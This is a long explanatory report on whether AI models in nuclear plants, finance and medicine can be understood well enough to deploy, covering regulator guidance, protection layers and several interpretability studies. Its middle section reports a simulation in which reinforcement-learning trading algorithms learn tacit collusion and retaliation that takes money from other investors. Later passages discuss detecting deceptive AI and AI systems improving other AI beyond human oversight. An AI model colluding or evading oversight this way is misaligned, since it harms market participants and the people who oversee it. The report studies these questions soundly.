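Most of the AI in American nuclear plants handles documents. Plants must record every incident and show that they comply with regulations, so their staff spend a lot of time searching archives. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon, which makes AI tools for the industry, announced that its assistant NIVA was available to plants across North America (Atomic Canyon, 2026). NIVA answers questions with references to the source records and finds past incidents similar to a current one. IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 operating American reactors could start using AI in 2026 and that most had begun to, according to a Russian news article, *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026).

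TerraPower founder Bill Gates said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that the company, which is building a new type of reactor in Wyoming, uses AI to check its plans and designs. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told the newspaper that AI helps his team draft regulatory and safety documents. He thinks it can get them "between 70 and 90%" of the way, after which an expert has to examine the result and take responsibility for it.

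There are fewer examples of AI that advises on running a reactor. Blue Wave AI Labs and two plant operators, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, developed a program that forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, the limits on how much heat it may produce. According to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave the program a prize. NIVA may also move from search towards advice, since Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting function later in 2026.

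AI control of a reactor is still at the research stage. The trade magazine POWER describes a project by Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company Nvidia to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

In other industries, small models already work closer to the equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, describes their use in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Some local controllers run small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state, and some suppliers build in models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency. The guide doesn't name the grids or plants that use them, so it is hard to say how common they are.

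### What the regulators say about safety functions

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) sort AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety and how independently the system acts. When a tool helps engineers maintain a safety system, people have time to check its output. But an error they miss could do serious harm, so the regulators want a robust way of checking. If a model directly controls the reactor or its protection, people may not have time to check its output, so either the model has to work or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage when it fails.

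The regulators don't ban AI from safety functions. They say that in some applications failure could be so serious that using AI would be "very challenging to justify", though better methods of analysis might change this. They know of no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, and they don't expect testing alone to give much assurance for most AI systems. In other applications, the benefits may outweigh the risk. For example, a machine that handles radioactive material in a sealed box might occasionally damage the box, but it reduces workers' radiation dose.

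The joint paper is not binding. The NRC, the American regulator, reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. This doesn't make approval easy. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, points out that American quality rules require a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of a system's logic. In his view, this has largely confined AI to non-safety roles.

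The NRC was also preparing a new AI strategy in 2026, but the officials quoted in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* talked mainly about saving their own staff time. The first working group of an IAEA network on operating plants deals with explainable AI, according to slides on the NRC website. The slides also describe a planned guidance document that would take account of a system's autonomy and its importance to safety.

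### Whether an explanation would be enough

Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and notice when one isn't working as expected. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC contrast this with AI systems, which give their users little information about how an output follows from the inputs. They suggest dividing an AI system into modules so that engineers can trace a fault to one of them. But they don't require a full explanation of the model before it is used, and they expect much of the confidence in a system to come from the equipment around the model.

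CISA recommends exploring models and tools that make decisions easier to understand, but says it is "an open question" whether such tools are adequate for operational technology. It is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Explaining a model wouldn't by itself solve this problem, because the model could still invent pump readings even if engineers understood why it did so.

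The warning doesn't cover every kind of machine learning, since CISA also describes small models that help keep equipment in a safe state. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure.

### Protection that works without understanding the model

The established alternative is to build several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on one component. For example, a reactor's protection system acts automatically when a measurement such as pressure passes a fixed limit, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a tired operator or a neural network.

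A simple device can also restrict what a model can do. Suppose a model sets the speed of a pump, and engineers have shown that any speed between 60 and 90 per cent of the maximum is safe in every condition the plant allows. A limiter that keeps the speed within this range makes even the model's worst output harmless. The engineers have to understand the pump and the limiter, but not the model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC regard such limits as a way to rely on the wider system instead of the AI component.

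Protection also makes testing more practical. Suppose a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, and a model's mistakes cause one demand a year. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an unprotected mistake will happen about once in 10,000 years. The protection system's failure rate has to come from its own tests. For the model, by the rule of three, three years of operation without triggering the protection would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does so less than once a year. Showing directly that the combination fails less than once in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without a failure.

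The calculation is invalid if one fault can affect both layers. If the model and the protection system read the same pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a normal value, the model may let the pressure rise while the protection system detects nothing. Engineers therefore need to know which inputs the model depends on, and behavioural tests can show this.

The system also needs a safe state to go to. Stopping the chain reaction ends most of a reactor's heat production but not all of it, so the cooling has to keep working afterwards. A power grid is harder to protect because disconnecting part of it can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power flows through other lines, which may then overload too. CISA lists cascading failure among the risks of AI in operational technology and recommends that operators be able to return to conventional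 automation or manual control. That works only if they can switch quickly enough and someone still knows how to run the system by hand.

### Mistakes that get past the protection

A model that does not control any equipment can still make an accident more likely. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. In the calculation above, five demands a year instead of one would raise the rate of unprotected failures from once in 10,000 years to once in 2,000 years. Checking whether each recommendation looks sensible would not reveal this increase.

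The mistake is more serious if the model's advice concerns the protection system. An error in a maintenance plan could leave a safety valve stuck, and an error in a design document could set a limit too high. The valve or limit would then fail to stop an accident, so the protection would no longer be independent of the model. A mistake by a language model that drafts safety documents can therefore be more serious than one by a model that adjusts a well-protected pump, even though the language model controls no equipment. The main safeguard is the expert who checks the draft, but a missing condition may be hard to notice in a fluent draft.

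Advice to operators has a similar weakness. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells the crew that a valve is closed, so they switch off a cooling pump. The automatic protection may respond, but in some situations the crew has to decide what to do next, and they would be relying on false information about the plant. The three regulators warn that people may trust an AI system so completely that they stop checking it and are no longer an effective backup. CISA adds that operators may lose the skills to work without the system, and recommends training them to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses.

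A model can detect most faults and still give many more false warnings than real ones. Suppose one pump in 1,000 fails each month, and a model warns of 95 per cent of these failures but also gives a false warning for 2 per cent of the healthy pumps. In a plant with 1,000 pumps, it would give about 20 false warnings a month and one real one. Staff who inspect 20 healthy pumps in a row may well ignore the next warning. For this reason, CISA tells operators to find out how a system's false positives compare with the number of real faults. They can do this from the system's outputs.

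Engineers also need to know where a model's training applies. The regulators describe a camera system trained to detect fires in an auxiliary building, which a plant might want to reuse in a room with safety equipment. The lighting and background would differ, and the model could have learned to rely on either. The obvious first step is to test it with realistic fires in the new room, and representation analysis might help engineers choose the tests.

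If many plants use the same model, they may share its mistakes. A wrong answer about a common type of valve could reach dozens of control rooms, and checking with another plant wouldn't help if its staff had asked the same model.

### Six neurons in a model that answers reactor questions

There is very little research on the internal representations of models for nuclear plants. Lee, a nuclear engineer at Hanyang University in Seoul, studied a version of Gemma 3 with about one billion parameters. Lee used 1,304 questions and answers that another language model had written from technical documents about boiling water reactors, fine-tuning Gemma on 80 per cent of them and keeping the rest for evaluation.

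He then compared the average activations of neurons in the last neural layer before and after fine-tuning. Six neurons stood out, five because they had become more active and one because it had become less active. Lee silenced them, separately and together, by setting their activations to zero, and measured the effect with BLEU. This score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many of an answer's words and short phrases also appear in a reference answer.

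| Version of the model | Average BLEU score |
| --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.027 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.150 |
| Neuron 1066 silenced | 0.147 |
| Neuron 890 silenced | 0.150 |
| Neuron 560 silenced | 0.152 |
| All six silenced | 0.139 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.123 and silencing all six neurons lowered it by 0.011, so about 91 per cent of the improvement remained. The drop was statistically significant, and Lee concludes that the six neurons form part of a circuit that holds the model's expertise, but the results support a much weaker claim. Lee doesn't report what happens when six randomly chosen neurons are silenced, so the drop may not even be specific to these six.

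BLEU is also a poor measure of expertise. It doesn't measure whether an answer is true, as Lee acknowledges, and it penalises extra words. The average answer shrank from 71.4 to 22.9 words after fine-tuning, which could explain part of the higher score even if the model had learned little about reactors.

Some examples show a loss that would matter in a plant. When asked about a complete loss of AC power, the fine-tuned model answered that steam-driven pumps would maintain the water level and that their controls needed batteries. With the six neurons silenced, it answered only that the power would be lost and the reactor would shut down. This example may not be typical, because the second answer is much shorter than the first, while silencing the neurons had little effect on the average length of answers.

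Lee also assigns roles to individual neurons. He calls neuron 176 a "procedural logic neuron" because silencing it made the model give a nonsensical answer about when to switch from one emergency procedure to another. But silencing this neuron had no statistically significant effect on the overall score. A better test would use many questions about procedures and a matched set about other topics.

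Lee suggests that operators could one day see which circuits are active when a model gives advice, and that regulators could monitor those circuits for changes. His experiment is far from supporting either use. It involved no plant measurements or operators, and it didn't test whether activity in the six neurons could distinguish correct advice from dangerous advice. An operator who saw "procedural logic" displayed as active might trust a wrong answer more.

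Models that use sensor data may be easier to check than language models. If a model predicts pump failures from temperature, vibration and flow, engineers could attempt the kind of proof that worked for the collision-avoidance networks. For a language model that advises a crew in an emergency, nobody can write down the full range of questions the crew might ask.

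## What must be known about a model before it trades or manages financial risk?

A trading model can help cause the event it predicts, unlike a model that predicts pump failures. If it predicts that a share price will fall and sells the shares, the sale can lower the price. Other traders, some of them also models, then react to the new price. A trading model's results therefore depend on what others in the market do, and harm can arise even if each model does exactly what its owner wants. Someone who fully understood one model might still not foresee that harm.

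### When a sensible limit makes a fall worse

A simple limiter can make a model's worst output harmless in a power plant, but in finance, a limit that protects one firm can do damage when many firms share it. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, and its risk model limits its holdings to ten times its own money. If the shares lose 1 per cent, they are worth $99 million and the fund's own money falls to $9 million. The limit is now $90 million, so the model sells $9 million of shares. The sale is sensible for the fund and, on its own, might hardly move the price.

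But suppose 100 funds use the same model, and every $900 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5 per cent. The first round of sales lowers the price further, which forces a second, smaller round, and so on. By the time the selling stops, the original fall of 1 per cent has grown to about 1.9 per cent. With 200 funds, it grows to about 5 per cent.

An inspector who studied one fund's model could find its selling rule and predict the first sale. To predict the size of the price fall, the inspector would also need to know how many other funds had similar rules and what they held. Firms that train different networks on the same price history may well end up with models that react similarly. Comparing the networks' features might reveal such similarities, but a more direct test would be to run all the models on the same hypothetical price fall and add up their sales.

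### Two learning traders in a simulated market

Models can also influence one another while they are learning. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where participants trade a new asset in every period. Each asset expires when its period ends, like an option on its last day. Two speculators know what the asset will be worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A third group ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them.

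The speculators' orders move the price against them, so they can make more money if both trade less. In a simplified version without noise, suppose the asset is worth 12 more than usual and each unit they buy raises the price by 1.

| Units bought by A and B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

If both speculators buy 4, neither can gain by changing only their own order, so this is the competitive outcome. Buying 3 each gives the highest joint profit, which is what a cartel would choose, but either speculator could gain at the other's expense by buying 4.5. Economists have generally thought that people need to communicate to keep up an arrangement like this.

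Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with algorithms that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation *s* and a column for every possible order *x*. The entry *Q*(*s*, *x*) estimates the total profit from placing that order now and the best orders afterwards. After each trade, the algorithm updates the entry it used:

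new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × highest *Q* in the next situation).

In the main experiments *α* was 0.01, so a single trade changed an entry only slightly, and *ρ* was 0.95, so later profits counted almost as much as immediate ones. A situation consisted of the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 price levels, 10 levels for each value and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. At first the algorithms chose many orders at random, but they did so less and less often until they always chose the order with the highest entry. They couldn't communicate, and neither knew anything about who else was trading.

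The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. With little noise trading, the algorithms' average profit was about 75 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or about 10 per cent more than they would have made by competing. Nearly all their profit came from the investors who ignored the news. Unlike the agents that ran past the coin, these algorithms had learned the goal they were given, which was to make money for themselves.

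### Retaliation and a useful mistake

Dou and colleagues identified two ways the algorithms learned to limit their order sizes. The first depends on the last price. Early in training, large orders looked best because the other algorithm was often trading at random. Once both regularly placed large orders, those orders earned less and their entries in the table fell. Through occasional random choices, the algorithms then learned that small orders did better after moderate price movements. Small orders by both algorithms kept price movements moderate, so this pattern sustained itself. After a big price movement, however, large orders still had the highest entries.

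The algorithms learned a strategy that discourages either one from trading too much. If one does, the price moves further than usual, and both place large orders in the next period. To test this, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to place a larger order for a single period. That algorithm made more money and the other made less, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also added unexpected noise orders. One worth 0.25 per cent of an algorithm's typical order caused no reaction on average, while those worth between 2.5 and 15 per cent all caused similar reactions. When the algorithms were no longer given the last price, they couldn't learn this strategy, and their extra profit disappeared.

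The second mechanism appeared when there was much more noise trading, which made the price a poor guide to what the other algorithm had done. When one algorithm was forced to trade more, the other did not retaliate, yet profits were still well above the competitive level. This happened because the algorithms correct estimates that are too high more readily than estimates that are too low. If an algorithm places a large buy order just as the noise traders also buy, the price jumps and the algorithm loses a lot of money. It then lowers its estimate of that order's value so far that it hardly ever tries the order again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the estimate becomes too high, but the algorithm keeps using that order and soon corrects it. Large orders are more exposed to this kind of luck, so both algorithms wrongly learn to avoid them, which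 raises the profits of both.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The extra profit was smallest at intermediate levels of noise, where neither mechanism worked particularly well. Under both mechanisms, when extra profits were higher, the market was less liquid and prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

### What one trader's table would reveal

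These algorithms are far easier to inspect than a neural network because everything each one has learned is in its table. With little noise trading, an inspector could compare rows that differ only in the last price and see that the best order gets larger after a big price movement. But many ordinary traders also react to recent prices. The algorithm's reaction raises profits above the competitive level only because the other algorithm has learned a matching one, which the inspector can't see in the first algorithm's table.

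With a lot of noise trading, the table would show low estimates for large orders, which looks like caution. The inspector couldn't tell from the table alone that the estimates are too low, because what large orders would really earn depends on the market and on the other algorithm.

Researchers separated the two mechanisms by intervening in the market. They changed one trader's order, much as an interpretability researcher changes one activation, and measured how the other trader responded. A supervisor could do the same with copies of several firms' models in a simulator. Analysing each model's activations could then help explain the reactions, for example by showing whether a network encodes how far the last price was from its usual level. The simulation would have to come first, because without it nobody would know there were reactions to explain.

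### Would real trading models do the same?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown rejects the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a reasonable point about the law, which Dou and colleagues agree focuses mainly on communication or shared intent. They define collusion by behaviour instead. They also acknowledge that some earlier researchers might not count the second mechanism as collusion, since it comes from a learning bias. But the investors on the other side of these trades lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

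It is less clear whether such behaviour would develop outside the simulation. The algorithms needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods before their strategies settled. At one period per second during normal American trading hours, that would take between three and 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading algorithms in simulated markets first, which removes this obstacle. However, the two algorithms in the study learned against each other, while real firms presumably train theirs separately. An algorithm trained on recorded prices would have no competitor to retaliate against it, so it might never learn the first mechanism. The bias against large orders doesn't depend on retaliation, so it seems more likely to develop when firms train their algorithms separately.

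Competition also helps, as the extra profits generally shrank and prices became more accurate when the researchers increased the number of algorithms towards nine. The July 2025 working paper had not been peer reviewed, and Dou and colleagues were then revising it for the *American Economic Review*. They call it a proof of concept and leave bubbles and crashes to later research. The paper is therefore evidence that learning traders can make a market less efficient, but not that they can cause a financial crisis.

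Giving algorithms less memory might prevent retaliation, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could strengthen the bias against large orders. A supervisor would therefore need to know which mechanism was at work before choosing a rule.

### Credit risk inside a language model

Research on the internal representations of financial models has mostly studied language models that read company news or loan applications, rather than systems that trade or manage risk. Tatsat and Shater (2025), who work at Barclays, say in *Beyond the Black Box* that their work is, to their knowledge, the first of its kind in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed the methods for financial services. Tatsat and Shater applied a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

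To label the features, Tatsat and Shater asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" while increasing one feature at the position of the X. For feature 471, the model gave a definition of credit risk. They then asked the model to rate statements about companies on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and compared its answers with human ratings that reflected each company's financial health or ability to repay its debts. Without any change to its features, the model rated 654 of the "very positive" statements correctly and called 769 "somewhat positive". Increasing feature 471 raised the number it rated correctly to 953. They report that accuracy improved in every category.

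This shows that the feature can affect the model's judgement, but not necessarily because it represents credit risk. A feature that made the model's answers more emphatic would also turn many "somewhat positive" ratings into "very positive" ones. The credit-risk interpretation would be much more convincing if steering an unrelated feature by the same amount didn't help.

Tatsat and Shater also looked for features that respond to biased language and used them to screen five short loan texts. The screen flagged "Loan denied due to high default rates among female entrepreneurs", which had a bias score of 0.36, and passed an assessment that mentioned only income and debt, which scored 0.25. The researchers found the features using biased sentences they had invented, and the prejudice in the flagged texts was explicit. The experiment tested whether features can detect biased wording, but it didn't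 test whether a model makes biased lending decisions. A lending model could discriminate through a cue such as the applicant's address and produce a text with nothing to flag.

Another experiment used features to predict from news headlines whether a share price would rise or fall. Stock ticker symbols tended to point to a rise and financial terms to a fall. There is no obvious reason a ticker symbol should be good news, so this could easily be a shortcut that works only in that collection of headlines. An analyst can at least see the possible shortcut and test the predictor on headlines from another period, which would be harder if the model's inputs had no labels.

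They also tried a safeguard against invented answers. If two finance features made up less than 20 per cent of the total activation, the system looked up official documents before answering. When asked about a filing deadline, the model gave a fuller answer with a source after the lookup, though its first answer had already included the main four-day deadline. A low share of finance features may suggest that an answer is vague, but it can't show that the answer is false, and a confident but invented answer full of financial terms might well pass this check.

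Tatsat and Shater say that real financial systems still make little use of these methods. Their experiments are demonstrations on small models, and none of those described here followed a bank's actual loans or trades to see whether the analysis improved a decision.

### What bank supervisors ask for

For 15 years, American banks followed guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with narrower guidance, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises it in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, banks should match their checks to the risk and complexity of their models, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

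The guidance describes two main kinds of evidence for validating a model. The first is evidence of "conceptual soundness", meaning that the method and its assumptions make sense for the purpose. Showing that a model relies on sensible features could support this. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. A record of accurate predictions is evidence of this kind.

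The OCC's summary doesn't settle whether good results can make up for not being able to explain a model. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. The guidance therefore doesn't prevent a bank from using a model that performs well but nobody can explain, though other rules might.

The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which would include most uses of language models. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use them. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other kinds of AI remain covered, which would include an ordinary neural network that estimates loan defaults. The OCC's summary doesn't make clear whether a trading algorithm that learns by trial and error would count as agentic.

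Elsewhere, supervisors have put more weight on explanation. Cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system* describes explainability as the ability to explain how a system works and why it produced a result, and reports that the Swiss supervisor FINMA made it a key point for banks in December 2024. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues argue in *Managing explanations* (2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, that explainability is essential for accountability and consumer trust, but that complex models are often difficult to explain. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reports that regulators may need to balance explainability and performance.

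Relying on a model's performance without an explanation of how it works is riskier in finance than it may seem. A model's record comes from a market in which competitors used other models, and the market changes if many of them adopt something similar. The funds in the example above could have had years of good results while only a few of them used the rule. Serious crises are also rare, so even a long record may not include one.

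Better explanations of individual models wouldn't fully solve the problem of many models reacting in the same way. The OCC's summary covers how each bank manages its own models, including those it buys from vendors, but not what happens if many banks buy the same one. Many of the firms most likely to use trading models that learn, such as hedge funds, aren't banks, so this guidance doesn't apply to them. To find shared reactions before a crisis exposes them, some authority would need access to models from many firms and a way to run them together.

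## Should understanding be a condition of deployment?

A supervisor who can't run every firm's models together could still impose a simpler rule that no firm may use a model nobody understands. Whether that rule makes sense, in finance or elsewhere, depends on what counts as understanding. Researchers have a nearly complete account of the computation only for very small networks, such as the one that adds numbers by rotation. A regulator could ask for less, such as a model simple enough for people to read, or an answer to a single question, such as whether a driving model's braking depends on the traffic light.

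### The pneumonia model that doctors never used

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project that rejected its most accurate model because nobody could interpret it. In the mid-1990s, the project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient.

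Another model in the project, made up of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team took this rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so these patients had probably gone straight to hospital or into intensive care, and the treatment had kept more of them alive. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

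The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew how to fix that fault, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar faults they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

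Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues tried a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's data sets. It computes

*g*(risk) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>),

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is one fact about the patient, such as age, and *f*<sub>j</sub> is a curve showing how much that fact raises or lowers the risk score. The second sum covers ten pairs of facts that matter in combination, and *g* converts a probability to a scale on which the contributions add up. A doctor can look at each curve separately and redraw it if it is wrong. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others.

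| Model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Curves for single facts | 0.854 |
| Curves for single facts and pairs | 0.858 |

Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, both did slightly worse than the curves. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set, so the best readable model roughly matched the neural networks.

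The curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in the last two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care. So the fear of further faults seems to have been justified, although this doesn't prove that the original network had learned them too.

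But the team might have found these faults without a readable model. The data contained only 46 facts about each patient. An analyst could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in each record, watched the network's predicted risk fall, and then done the same for the other facts. The advantage of the readable rule was that people could notice the pattern without looking for it. This advantage could be much greater for a driving model, whose input is millions of unnamed pixel values.

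Whether the asthma pattern is a fault also depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know which patients will die under ordinary care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without that care. Someone who asked how the data were produced might have seen the problem before training the model.

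### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also objects to keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead, so she argues that it must be wrong in some cases. Even if the explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, users can't tell when it is wrong.

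An explanation can match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both factors are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model never uses race.

This criticism applies most directly to explanations fitted to a model's outputs. Researchers who change an activation and measure the result are testing the model itself. But Rudin's warning does apply to attribution graphs, which rely on a replacement model, so their developers check the findings in the original model.

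Rudin's main example of a readable alternative comes from the courts. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American judges use in bail and parole decisions, depends on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that was about as accurate on data from Broward County in Florida and has only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. To find such a model, the algorithm minimises

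share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules.

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Short models also give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people make errors in 1 per cent of the entries on a 130-entry form, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin says she hasn't yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box, despite working on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped her team more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data that they could correct. However, her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a credit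 history. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

Her rule looks workable today for credit scoring, but it would be harder to apply to driving, where the stakes are higher. The nearest readable alternative to an end-to-end driving model is software that works in stages, like the system whose intermediate labels helped investigators reconstruct the Tempe crash. Under her rule, a carmaker could use an end-to-end model only if it performed better than the staged software, but comparing their rates of fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

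The effect of Rudin's rule depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the company must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. The paper acknowledges that this would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions. Such proof is close to impossible, so the strict version amounts to a ban. Rudin also suggests a milder rule, under which companies would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule would be much easier to meet, and it would still force companies to try interpretable methods.

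### Amodei's race against capability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants more understanding for a different reason. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he expected AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He argues that developers can't learn much by asking such a system whether it is deceptive, just as nobody can reliably identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants a check-up, similar to an MRI scan, that has a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems.

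Amodei also says that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, because developers can't fully set limits on its errors. But engineers can sometimes set such limits from outside the model, for example by fitting a pump with a limiter. His mortgage example is more convincing, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

Even so, Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to scan their models, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported export controls on chips, hoping that a lead of one or two years over China would leave time to improve interpretability methods. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interpretability. Amodei writes that the company will try to use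 it as an advantage in industries whose customers need explanations.

In the essay, Anthropic's goal was that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, while Amodei's own strong bet was on a reliable "MRI" for AI models within five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares the second estimate with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027, and warns that the gap will put policymakers in a difficult position. Published results from 2026 are well short of the 2027 goal. In the AuditBench experiments, internal tools helped only a little under the most favourable conditions and did harm under others.

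*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei by a researcher who once held a similar view, doubts that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards. Its author thinks people judge behavioural methods by a strict standard that interpretability wouldn't meet either. The post recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability, setting traps that might lead a model to reveal its intentions, and training it to be more forthcoming. If that is right, requiring a scan to clear every advanced model before use could mean waiting for a scan that never becomes good enough.

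In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West said they don't think people need to understand every parameter, but want them to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Even partial understanding can help catch risks early. They worry that AI systems are now improving other AI systems in cycles that people can't follow, so people may understand the systems less even as performance improves.

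This position is easier to defend than a demand for complete understanding, but a regulator couldn't enforce "enough insight" without deciding what the insight is for. Partial understanding can also create false confidence. Barez and colleagues still list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

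Opponents of making understanding a general condition of deployment argue that careful trials matter more than explanations. They point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Critics have called it a "lethal prejudice" to choose a less accurate model because people can understand it, since some hospital patients may die of illnesses that the more accurate model would have found.

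*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. A correct warning does no good if the doctor ignores it, so the team of doctor and model could do better with the less accurate model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees with Rudin and argues that even approximate explanations can make such teams more accurate. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that legal scholars and philosophers led by Boris Babic doubt the benefits of these explanations. Researchers can settle much of this by giving doctors the same model with and without explanations and counting their mistakes.

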